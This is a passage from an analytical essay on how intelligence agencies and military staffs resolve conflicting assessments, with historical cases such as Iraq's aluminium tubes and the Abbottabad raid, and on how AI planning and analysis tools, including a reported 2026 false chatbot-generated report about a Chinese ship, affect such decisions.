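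This saves ministers from judging between agencies, and it forces people with different evidence to explain their reasoning to one another. However, the experts who disagree may not be included. In 2002, specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff objected that a government dossier was too certain about Iraq's chemical weapons. Their superiors overruled them, partly because of a new report from MI6 that was too secret for the specialists to see. MI6 withdrew the report in 2003 as unreliable. Butler concluded that the specialists should have seen it.

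Butler also found that several of the committee's key judgments had not reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. According to *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), the government responded by creating the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. That office sets common standards, and analysts use its Probability Yardstick to express likelihood and a separate scale for confidence. The yardstick leaves gaps between its ranges, so an estimate of 80% has only one correct term, "highly likely". British analysts separate probability from confidence much as Americans do, although their committee doesn't publish dissents.

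### Competing assessments in Israel

Before October 1973, Israel's government relied on military intelligence for its national assessment. The service's leaders believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israeli airfields. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, after weeks of visible preparations that the service had dismissed as exercises.

The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, recommended that other organisations assess threats as well. The foreign ministry and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, strengthened their own research departments. Military intelligence set up a small unit, which still exists, to argue against prevailing views.

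The reform was a reasonable response to a monopoly, but 1973 is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the United States already had several intelligence agencies and in the first days of October they too judged a major attack unlikely. In May, the State Department's intelligence bureau had warned that war by the autumn could become more likely than not, but it dropped that view before the attack.

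Israel's several intelligence assessment organisations also failed to prevent the surprise attack of 7 October 2023. The New York Times reported that November that Israel had obtained a Hamas attack plan more than a year before the attack. In July 2023 an analyst in the signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Most of the security establishment believed that Israel had deterred Hamas. Having several organisations offers little protection if they share the same belief. Military intelligence also still had far more staff and influence than the others.

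### George and Betts on competing advice

In 1972 the American political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy, in which officials with different views would argue their cases in front of the president, who would otherwise tend to hear a compromise that advisers had reached among themselves. George thought this would work only if the advocates had roughly equal access to information, analytical staff and influence, and if there was time for a real debate. He also thought the president had to take part, and that a neutral official should strengthen weak cases and look for options that nobody was defending.

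In a 1978 article on why intelligence failures are inevitable, Richard Betts argued that the evidence before a surprise is usually ambiguous and that leaders often fail to act on warnings they receive. If every side gets the resources to make its best case, the leader may end up with several good arguments and no better way to choose between them. Betts feared that this could cause paralysis, or let leaders pick whichever argument suited what they already believed. He also doubted the value of permanent devil's advocates, because people learn to ignore someone whose job is to object.

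George and Betts differ mainly on whether debate can resolve the ambiguity. It sometimes can. If Agency B learns that Agency A has photographed fuel trucks, it may realise that the radio silence is deliberate. But if both agencies have seen all the same evidence and still disagree about what the enemy's leader intends, more debate may not help. George's conditions are also hard to meet in a crisis, because time is short and some agencies are much more powerful than others. Betts's objection, though, applies more strongly to a leader who must choose between the agencies than to one who can combine their estimates and compare the result with a threshold.

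### Four disputes

Four well-known disputes test these arguments, though none is known to have depended on AI. The first two predate the use of language models in intelligence work, and public accounts of the other two describe people weighing evidence differently.

| Dispute | What conflicted | How leaders saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's aluminium tubes, 2002 | Whether the tubes were for centrifuges or rockets | A majority view with named dissents | Invaded Iraq in 2003 |
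| Bin Laden's hideout, 2011 | The probability that he was there | Numbers, debated in person | Raided the compound |
| Origins of Covid-19, from 2021 | Natural infection or a laboratory accident | A count of agencies with confidence levels | No single decision depended on the answer |
| Damage to Iran's nuclear sites, 2025 | Whether the delay was months or years | A leaked early assessment and public statements | The president kept to his first claim |

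Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA judged that they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main centrifuge experts, thought they were probably for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The agencies produced the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate in less than a month. Its key judgments adopted the majority view and noted the Energy Department's disagreement, while the State Department explained its dissent in a box.

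The Energy Department still agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme, so the main conclusion stood even though the best-qualified experts rejected some of the most important evidence for it. The public version attributed the view that the tubes were for rockets to unnamed specialists, so readers couldn't tell that these included the government's centrifuge experts. After the invasion, inspectors found that the tubes were most likely for rockets. The dissent was correct and on record, but it had little effect. A better presentation might not have prevented the war, because the administration had other reasons for it.

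In 2010 the CIA found a suspicious compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and watched it for months without identifying Osama bin Laden. By spring 2011, officials' estimates of the probability that he lived there ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put it at about 60%. He had worked at the agency through its failure on Iraqi weapons, and told President Obama that the circumstantial case for those weapons had been stronger than the case for bin Laden's presence. Mark Bowden recounts in *The Finish* that Obama cut the discussion short by calling the odds 50–50. On 29 April, the day after a final meeting with his advisers, Obama ordered the raid, and bin Laden was in the compound.

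If Obama's threshold for a raid was about 40%, nearly all the estimates supported it, and arguing further over whether the probability was 60% or 95% could not have changed the order. The earlier months of waiting gave the CIA time to look for better evidence and the commandos time to rehearse. By late April, the CIA was unlikely to find much new evidence, and a leak could have ruined the operation.

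Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser later argued that advisers can always reduce such a range to a single probability. In their view, a confidence level is most useful when it indicates whether new information might change the estimate, because this would help a leader decide whether to wait. Under ICD 203, a confidence level instead describes how good the basis for a judgment is. If an agency has poor evidence about the brigade and no prospect of getting anything better, a low confidence level gives the commander no reason to delay.

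US intelligence agencies have disagreed about the origins of Covid-19. In August 2021, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought natural infection more likely, all with low confidence. The FBI favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, and the remaining agencies could not decide. The Energy Department came to favour the laboratory theory in 2023 and the CIA in January 2025, both with low confidence. ODNI's 2021 summary attributed the split mainly to differences in how agencies weighed the reporting and the gaps in it.

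News coverage often treated each change as a vote. Counting votes gives low-confidence and moderate-confidence judgments the same weight, and it treats agencies as independent even though they read much the same evidence. An agency that moves from undecided to low confidence may have changed its estimate only slightly. The CIA said it still considered both explanations plausible. The dispute lasted for years, but it isn't a clear example of decision paralysis, because governments could improve laboratory safety and monitor animal markets without settling it.

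American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, and President Trump announced they had been "obliterated". Two days later, news organisations reported an early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months. The agency had prepared the assessment in about a day and had low confidence in it. The CIA's director then said that new intelligence showed several key facilities had been destroyed and that Iran would need years to rebuild them. In July the Pentagon estimated the delay at one to two years.

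These assessments partly addressed different questions. A destroyed plant might take years to rebuild, but a country with hidden centrifuges and a stock of enriched uranium could make progress towards a bomb much sooner. Inspectors could not account for Iran's stock after the strikes. A proper comparison would have required asking both agencies the same question, such as how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Instead, officials attacked the leak and the president repeated the claim he had made before any assessment existed.

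Conflicting assessments did not clearly make a decision come too late in any of the four cases. Abbottabad came closest to George's ideal, because the president heard the debate and there was enough time to hold it. The disputes over the tubes and the damage in Iran fit Betts's second fear, that leaders will choose the answer they prefer. But these cases can't show how often disagreement causes paralysis, because missed opportunities seldom become as famous as wars or raids.

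### When dissent becomes risky

Recorded dissent is useful only if people are willing to dissent. In spring 2025 the National Intelligence Council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing a criminal gang's activities in the United States, contradicting a claim the administration was using to justify deportations. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy in May, and her office accused them of politicising intelligence. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose early assessment of the Iran strikes had angered the president. The Pentagon cited only a loss of confidence.

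*What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching analysts to stay silent. Outsiders can't easily measure judgments that analysts decided not to write. If Curlee is right, though, agreement between American agencies is weaker evidence than it used to be, because some of it may reflect fear.

Agencies also have to see each other's work before they can object to it. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) cites eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter, who said the sharing of intelligence on Iran and other threats across the government and with Congress has slowed, and in some cases temporarily stopped. Two agencies could then hold contradictory assessments without anyone noticing, as happened with the two records of the school in Minab.

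### Sources and ratings for AI outputs

Intelligence agencies treat each judgment in an estimate as the work of identifiable people who can explain their sources and defend their reasoning. ICD 203 requires analysts to describe the methods behind their judgments, which should include any classifier or language model they used. According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies adopted a standard in December 2024 for citing open-source and commercial information, including AI-backed services.

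The most direct rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It required agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI had produced or substantially influenced the data they received. Agencies could omit the notice to protect operations, sources or security. The directive also required them to keep data traceable through a model as far as practicable, list their models in a shared registry, and design AI so that analysts could comply with ICD 203.

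A label saying only that AI was used doesn't help much in comparing two assessments, whether they conflict or agree. If two agencies use the same language model, their agreement may reflect a single error by that model. A Senate bill would require more detailed labels on intelligence that could support lethal targeting. These labels would have to name the model, describe what it did, list a contact who can answer questions about it, and stay visible to everyone who later handles the data. For other intelligence, the bill calls only for a study of whether agencies should mark and track AI-generated information.

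The bill could also weaken part of the existing system. Directive 505 makes the intelligence community's chief data officer responsible for minimum standards on documenting training data. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) says the bill would repeal the law establishing that post. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that the House committee's version would establish a chief AI officer for the agencies. That official could take over the work if Congress or ODNI assigned it.

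Rating a model's output is harder than labelling it. Suppose Agency A's classifier gives a vehicle a "confidence score" of 0.8 for the label "launcher". This score is not the probability that the brigade will launch, nor is it a confidence level in the sense of ICD 203, because the model may give the same score to a sharp picture and a cloudy one. An analyst who copies the score into a report as 80% skips three necessary steps: finding out how often vehicles with that score turn out to be launchers, working out what a launcher in the field implies about a launch, and rating the evidence.

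### What British officials made of AI intelligence

Hughes and colleagues conducted the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) study for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. CETaS is part of the Alan Turing Institute. Between June 2023 and January 2024, they held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials received fictional results from a classifier during a simulated threat to an election.

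The decision-makers generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. In the brigade's case, they would presumably accept a classifier's vehicle count more readily than a language model's explanation of why the vehicles had moved. They were also more willing to rely on AI when a non-AI source supported it, which is sensible if that source is independent.

Because readers' technical knowledge varied greatly, the researchers recommended presenting AI results in layers, with a main assessment that non-specialists could understand and details of the system's performance available on request. They also proposed standard wording for the limits of AI, formal accreditation of systems, and short expert briefings before important decisions that depend on AI.

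Their report warns that checking a model's output by hand could use up the time the model had saved. When one model's output becomes another's input, errors can build up in ways that are hard to trace. But the researchers think refusing to use AI would also breach British standards if analysts then missed important evidence in a mass of data.

The study is small, and officials may behave more carefully than usual when they know researchers are watching. The exercise centred on one hypothetical classifier, so it can't show what ministers would do if two systems disagreed. The study also excluded AI-based intelligence from allies, which might include a foreign model's output that contradicts what a British minister has already been told. The findings predate the newest language models, but the preference for outside corroboration probably doesn't depend much on how capable a model is.

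### Whether anyone can dissent from a model

Directive 505 gave staff the right to review, challenge and reject an AI finding. That protects analysts who disagree with a model, but it creates no record of the correct findings they reject. If Agency C's staff overrule their model's estimate of 55% and report 20%, the joint estimate includes only the 20%. ICD 203 requires analysts to report significant differences in analytic judgment, and its example is a difference between two agencies. It does not clearly require an agency to report a difference between its own analysts' judgment and its software's output.

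Reporting every disagreement between analysts and models would overwhelm readers, since models can give different answers to the same question. A more practical rule would be to keep the rejected output with the analyst's reasons, and to mention it in the assessment only if it would change the recommended action. Agencies could later use these records to check whether the analysts or the models had been right more often.

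In Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), CIA deputy director Michael Ellis says AI tools will help draft key judgments and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but "won't do the thinking for our analysts". He also says the agency recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes that report as written without human involvement, and says Ellis expects AI co-workers in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

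A tool that checks drafts could make disputes easier to settle, for instance by flagging that an analyst has omitted another agency's dissent. It could also make weak assessments look better, because a language model can easily add a probability term, an alternative hypothesis and a list of indicators to a judgment with hardly any evidence behind it. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

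Language models also change the argument between George and Betts. George worried that weaker agencies would lack the staff to argue their case, but a language model could draft a polished brief for them in minutes. However, the article also says that these models produce many hypotheses that are convincing but wrong. A leader could end up with five well-argued papers based on the same two photographs, which is close to what Betts feared.

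### The missing public case

No two intelligence agencies' AI systems are publicly known to have given contradictory answers to the same question. Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, writes that AI systems are already competing within the government and that consensus between them is unlikely, but he gives no example. He adds that agreement between them would make surprise more likely. This is a fair warning about systems that share data or training, but it goes too far as a general rule, since agreement based on separate evidence should make a government more confident.

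The clearest recent failure linked to AI in an intelligence report involved premature planning rather than decision paralysis. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning a response, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The report was false, and someone had used AI in preparing it. A contradictory assessment at the start might have usefully delayed the planning.

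The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that conflicts between AI analyses are rare. Agencies keep their assessments secret, and analysts usually turn a model's output into their own judgment before anyone outside the agency sees it. A conflict between two models would then look like an ordinary disagreement between two teams. The Senate bill would make agencies track only AI incidents that compromised a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, so conflicting results from two working systems would not count.

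## How military staffs choose when planning tools disagree

An intelligence agency can publish two conflicting views side by side, but a military staff must produce one order. American headquarters that command several armed services use the joint planning process to write that order. The process gives them several chances to notice a disagreement, and AI tools can now do part of the work at most of its steps.

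### From mission to order

The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)* lists seven steps: planning initiation, mission analysis, development of courses of action, analysis and wargaming, comparison, approval, and writing the plan or order. In mission analysis, the staff works out what it must achieve and with what forces. Intelligence officers describe what the enemy might do, usually including the most likely and most dangerous actions. For the missile brigade, these might be an exercise and a launch. Planners can prepare for both, so Agencies A and B don't have to agree before planning starts.

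Planners then develop options. Under joint doctrine, each option must be able to accomplish the mission with the forces available and with acceptable losses and risk, and it must differ clearly from the others. Software can easily fail to meet the last requirement, for example by offering five versions of the same air strike.

In the wargame, the staff plays out its own move, the enemy's reaction, and its response for each option. An intelligence officer usually plays the enemy. The results depend heavily on judgment. The Dupuy Institute, which studies data from past battles, notes that American doctrine has no formal method for estimating combat power, even though such estimates strongly influence who wins a staff's wargame. According to a U.S. Army article, the service's schools teach no standard wargame, and staffs improvise rules and hope that one of their members is interested in the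 subject. Two staffs could therefore score the same plan differently even without AI.

The staff compares the options, often in a weighted matrix, and recommends one. The commander can accept it, change it, combine it with another or reject them all. The staff then writes the order.

### How a small change of weights reverses the choice

Suppose the wargame gives each of the commander's options a score from 1 to 10 on three criteria, where higher is better:

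| | Protects the aircraft | Avoids escalation | Keeps aircraft flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike first | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Disperse | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Stay | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Two planning tools use these scores. Each multiplies every score by the weight of its criterion and adds the results. Tool 1 gives protecting the aircraft a weight of 40%, avoiding escalation 35% and the third criterion 25%. Tool 2 moves five percentage points from the first criterion to the second, so its weights are 35%, 40% and 25%.

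| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strike first | **6.30** | 5.95 |
| Disperse | 6.20 | **6.30** |
| Stay | 5.80 | 6.20 |

The strike falls from first place to last. The tools agree on every fact, so new satellite pictures couldn't reconcile them. If the weight on flying stays at 25%, the strike scores highest when the weight on avoiding escalation is below about 36%, dispersal between 36% and 42%, and staying above 42%. Few commanders could honestly say whether avoiding escalation deserves a weight of 35% or 43%. A staff that showed these switching points, rather than just a single total of 6.30, would make clear that the matrix can't settle the choice.

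Small errors in the scores matter just as much. If the strike should score 8 instead of 9 for protecting the aircraft, its total under Tool 1 drops to 5.90 and dispersal ranks first. Staffs estimate combat power loosely, so an error of one point is quite likely.

The type of scale can change the answer too. In some matrices, staffs rank the options on each criterion, with 1 as the best, and choose the option with the lowest weighted total. With ranks in place of scores, staying wins under both sets of weights and dispersal comes last. Staying is far worse than dispersal at protecting the aircraft, scoring 1 against 6, but it ranks only one place lower on that criterion.

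Ranks also make it easy to weight the criteria backwards. Because the lowest total wins, the most important criterion needs the largest multiplier. With multipliers of 3, 2 and 1, the strike wins with 11 points against 12 for staying. If someone numbers the criteria 1, 2 and 3 in order of importance and uses those numbers as multipliers, the least important criterion has the most influence, and staying wins with 8 points against 13 for the strike.

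A more serious problem is that the matrix omits the probability of a launch. The strike's score of 9 for protecting the aircraft is valid only if the brigade is about to fire. If the brigade is on an exercise, a strike would start a war without protecting anything. A tool based on an unstated assumption of a launch and one based on an exercise could give opposite advice, and the staff would then repeat the dispute between Agencies A and B as a dispute about plans. The staff can avoid this by scoring each option twice, once for a launch and once for an exercise, and weighting the two results by the pooled probability.

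Commanders can give their staffs less to argue about by approving the criteria and weights before anyone sees the scores. This also makes it harder for a staff officer to adjust the weights until a favourite plan scores highest. If software does the scoring, someone must check that it uses the commander's weights and not the vendor's defaults.

### Trials of AI planners

The clearest public figures on speed come from a series of US Air Force experiments in which software and human teams answer the same simulated battle problems. In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude said that software had generated about ten courses of action in seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. He added that not all of the software's options were viable. The Air Force later reported that in another round, software was up to 90% faster than the human teams, which took about 19 minutes.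 It also reported that 97% of the best program's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human teams' options.

The 97% figure is for the best of several programs, so it probably overstates what a headquarters would get from a program chosen in advance. The Air Force's summaries also omit how often two vendors' programs recommended the same option, which is the figure most relevant to conflicting advice.

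Fast planning software can shift a staff's work from inventing plans to rejecting them. In one of the Air Force experiments, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem, with an error rate similar to that of people. A staff that spent one minute on each solution would need about five hours to read one vendor's solutions to a single problem. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, argues that the scarcest resource in a headquarters is now the willingness to say no. The Air Force numbers support this, at least for software that doesn't narrow its own list.

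A plan's rating also depends on what the testers measure. In 2024, Army researchers tested COA-GPT, a language-model planner, in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II. It achieved the mission better than other AI methods but lost more friendly troops. Whether it is the better planner depends on the weight given to casualties, just as in the matrix. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) discusses the same system and warns against relying too much on metrics.

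Army schools have tried AI on other parts of the process. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial at the Army's Command and General Staff College that compared a staff of 14 students with two students who used a set of AI agents built on a Palantir platform. The agents prepared estimates and intelligence material for mission analysis. The trial is a good test of how much labour the agents replace, but it ends before there are any plans to choose between. An article in Military Strategy Magazine cites experiments with theater army staff at the Army War College as reason to doubt that language models are suitable for operational and strategic planning in the near term. That may change because models are improving quickly, but somebody would still need to give them the weights for comparing plans.

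### Who may settle the conflict

Planning tools can rank options, but the commander decides and may choose one that every tool ranked last. Below the commander, responsibility depends on the subject of the disagreement. The intelligence staff, called J-2 in a joint headquarters and G-2 in an Army one, is responsible for assessing the enemy. The operations staff, J-3 or G-3, directs current operations. If a planning tool assumes that the brigade will launch and J-2 thinks an exercise is more likely, J-3 can ask J-2 to reconsider or take the matter to the commander. J-3 should not keep the tool's assumption just because the plan depends on it.

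AI could blur this division. Instructions for a training exercise, published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, tell Claude to act as both the intelligence (G-2) and operations (G-3) teams of an Army corps in a scenario set in 2030. They sensibly require it to ask for missing information, such as the unit and the commander's intelligence questions, before it starts. In a real headquarters, the two staffs can catch each other's mistakes, but when one model plays both, a misreading of the enemy can enter the plan unchecked.

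Strikes go through further checks. In vetting, intelligence analysts, some from outside the command, check that the evidence about a target is accurate, including what the target is and where it is. In validation, the command checks that attacking it would still serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Vetting should therefore settle a disagreement over whether a building is a school or a depot, as it should have at Minab, while validation should settle whether a real depot is worth attacking.

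A military lawyer advises on whether an attack would be lawful, including whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In American forces the commander makes the decision, though going ahead against recorded legal advice is a serious step. The lawyer relies on the facts in the file, and may advise that an attack on a school is lawful if the file wrongly identifies the building as an arms depot.

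Coalition partners can usually refuse to let their own aircraft, bases or intelligence support an attack. Officers often call this a red card. A red card doesn't always stop the attack, because another member may carry it out alone. During the 1999 war over Kosovo, allied governments objected to some of NATO's targets, while the United States flew some missions under its own command.

All these people are potential veto players in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, and conflicting AI outputs could give any of them a reason to object. Much of the delay would come from sending a disagreement to the wrong person, such as asking a lawyer which satellite photograph is newer or an imagery analyst how much escalation the commander should risk. A headquarters can prepare by deciding who will settle each kind of disagreement and how long they will have.

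### The people who connect the systems

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) uses the term "integrators" for the people who decide which tools a staff uses, what data those tools receive and how their results appear on screen. It places them between the developers who build an AI system and the political or military leaders who use it. The paper argues that when something goes wrong, investigators tend to blame either a design fault or user error and overlook how the system was integrated.

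Müller and colleagues use historical examples to show why the work is hard. Aeroplanes existed from 1903, but no pilot landed one on a moving ship until 1917, and aircraft carriers also needed devices to stop a plane on a short deck. In 1942 the Japanese navy repeatedly used the same codeword for Midway. American codebreakers worked out where the attack would come, partly by tricking the Japanese into using the word again. Müller and colleagues say that training the codes' users better could have prevented this, even if the mathematics behind the codes had been sound.

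One proposed process for an AI system that advises on going to war begins with developers, integrators and users agreeing on what the system should do. Integrators then make sure that it complements other intelligence sources, train users to interpret the results, and plan for shutting it down in an emergency. Feedback from real decisions will be poor because nobody can rerun history to see whether a pre-emptive war was necessary, whereas a navy may discover that its secret code has been broken when the enemy acts on a message. This makes testing beforehand more important.

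Integrators can decide whether a platform shows two conflicting estimates or merges them, record which model version produced each one, and make sure a contradiction reaches someone with the authority to settle it. Before the Minab strike, this responsibility was unclear, since some staff expected Maven to catch bad data and Palantir says that was not its job.

In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) suggest how a headquarters might test such an arrangement. In their design for the Brazilian armed forces, a coordinating agent divides a request among specialised agents, and a person must approve any recommendation that would affect operations or weapons. They propose measuring the time to produce an option, the quality of recommendations, the share of recommendations with a complete chain of evidence, resistance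 to attack, and the burden on supervisors, including how often they override the system and how long they take to approve.

They have not built a prototype. An override rate would also be hard to interpret, since a low rate could mean either that the advice was good or that people had stopped reading it. Comparing overrides with later events would help tell which. None of the five measures counts how often the specialised agents contradict one another, and a coordinating agent could settle such conflicts before any human saw them.

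### The pace of the Iran campaign

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. If a final review took 30 minutes per target, 1,000 reviews would take 500 hours, or 21 people working for the full 24 hours. Central Command's civilian-protection team had one person left, who could have spent an average of at most 86 seconds on each target, even working nonstop.

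This exaggerates the pressure, because staffs had probably prepared many of the targets before the war and could have reviewed them then. But if analysts approve a building long before an attack, it can change in the meantime. At that pace, the staff could do little more on the day than confirm old files, unless they chose a few to examine closely.

Checking only the targets with alerts about outdated intelligence would have needed far fewer people. If one target in ten had such an alert, spending 30 minutes on each flagged target would have taken 50 hours, or about two people working around the clock for a day. The true share might have been much higher. Still, the senior officers who reportedly bypassed such alerts could have reviewed the flagged targets without reviewing all the others.

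The campaign's speed is weak evidence that conflicting analyses don't cause paralysis. When a commander has a list of 1,000 targets, the staff can set aside a disputed one and strike the next. It can't do that when choosing between dispersing aircraft and striking a missile brigade first, because the disagreement concerns the only decision to be made. With a long target list, the staff should be able to pause over doubtful files with little delay to the campaign, which makes its failure to do so harder to excuse.

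### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, a false report about a Chinese ship nearly led the US to board it at sea. Lillis and Cohen based their account on four people familiar with the episode. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI to rewrite this conclusion as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.

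Commanders treated the report as accurate and prepared to intercept the ship. In the CNN paragraphs quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four sources described the plans to intercept. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third person said military aircraft were already in the air.

Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

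CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot misread an ambiguous industrial part, as the CIA misread Iraq's aluminium tubes, or invented the finding. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official quoted in Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) thought this made little difference, since the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Many outlets repeated the story within days, but they relied on CNN's article and do not confirm it independently. Some details also differ between outlets. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), for instance, places the analyst in the Pacific branch itself.

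Nothing in CNN's account suggests that anyone produced a second assessment of the cargo before the forces began to move. Readers of the report could easily have believed otherwise, because it drew on a manifest, open sources and intercepts, which sound like three kinds of evidence supporting one another, but a single chatbot had interpreted all three. The standard format hid this further, because it apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

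A specialist in nuclear materials who read the manifest, or pictures of the ship being loaded, could have provided a useful contradiction. Asking a second chatbot about the same manifest would have been quicker but less reliable, since different models often make the same mistake. Checking would probably have carried little risk. A cargo ship covers only a few hundred nautical miles in a day, so planners would seldom lose it by waiting several hours unless it was close to port. The risk of a clash with China would have justified that delay.

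Such a report needs corroboration even when the software is good. Suppose one ship in 1,000 carries nuclear weapon components, and a chatbot recognises every such cargo but raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 ships it would raise one correct alarm and about ten false ones, so an alarm would be right only about 9% of the time. If other evidence had already narrowed the search to a group in which one ship in 50 carried components, the figure would rise to 67%. Neither figure seems high enough to justify boarding a Chinese ship without another source.

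The episode can also be read more favourably. Sending up aircraft and readying a boarding team are reversible steps that keep an option open. A last check before using force is a normal part of an operation, and this one worked, though dangerously late. If procedure required the check, it would probably have caught the next error as well. But if one officer merely happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through. CNN did not report what led officials to look again. Its sources said that there had been similar AI errors before and that the military has no single standard for verifying AI output.

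Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, is among the senior officers in AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). AP published it at the end of May, months before CNN revealed the incident, and it is not publicly known whether he was thinking of the ship.

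## Rules for deciding within minutes when sensors conflict

The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship had time to reread a report, but a missile warning centre has far less time. A Soviet intercontinental missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine could have arrived sooner. A warship may have only seconds to identify an incoming object. That is too little time to send a dispute back to the agencies, so planners decide beforehand how much agreement between sensors each action requires.

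### Two physically different sensors

American missile warning relies on dual phenomenology, which means confirming a launch with two sensors that detect different physical effects. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor soon after launch and ground radars then track the missile. The radars pick up a submarine-launched missile within minutes and an intercontinental one several minutes later. Satellites can mistake sunlight for a rocket motor, but sunlight gives a radar nothing to track. Falling space debris can fool a radar, but it no longer has a burning motor for a satellite to detect.

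The US Space Force follows this principle. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022) states that the warning satellites cannot provide unambiguous strategic warning on their own. The rule's weakness is that the second sensor may report too late. The Mitchell Institute (2022) warned that Russia and China are fielding low-flying hypersonic missiles that American ground radars can't track in time.

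Forces within range of shorter-range missiles accept less proof before issuing a warning. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which may since have replaced it. Regional commanders had adopted "assured" warning, the instruction's term for sending reports as fast as possible even though more of them are false. The commander would rather send people at the airfield to shelters needlessly than warn them after the missile brigade's missiles hit.

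Under the same instruction, a slow or absent participant can't hold up a warning. The unit that detects a launch opens a conference call and polls the others. If someone doesn't answer, the unit replies "Nothing Heard" and carries on. If the central warning centre can't join, the unit runs the call itself. If the report turns out to be false, the unit sends a cancellation. Nobody on the call is a veto player in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. In peacetime an operator must take two actions to release a message. A site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis, which saves time, but a crisis is also when an accidental release would do the most harm.

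### The arithmetic of sensor voting

Suppose each sensor detects 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1% of the periods without one, and that the sensors err independently. The chance that at least $k$ of $n$ sensors raise an alarm is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}q^{j}(1-q)^{n-j}$$

where $q$ is 0.9 during an attack and 0.01 otherwise. If the rule requires both of two sensors, it detects 0.9² = 81% of attacks and gives a false alarm 0.01² = 0.01% of the time. Accepting either sensor detects 99% of attacks, with false alarms about 2% of the time. Two of three gives 97.2% and about 0.03%, which beats a single sensor on both counts.

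If each period is a day, the rule requiring both sensors gives a false alarm about once in 27 years, and the rule accepting either gives seven a year. Requiring both suits an irreversible action, such as launching missiles, because the decision threshold for it is high. Accepting either suits sending people to shelters.

As in the Chinese ship example, an alarm is less likely to be real when attacks are rare. If the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, an alarm from both sensors is real only 45% of the time, compared with 99% in a crisis where the chance is 1 in 100. Officers are therefore right to consider the political situation, as long as they don't let it outweigh all other evidence.

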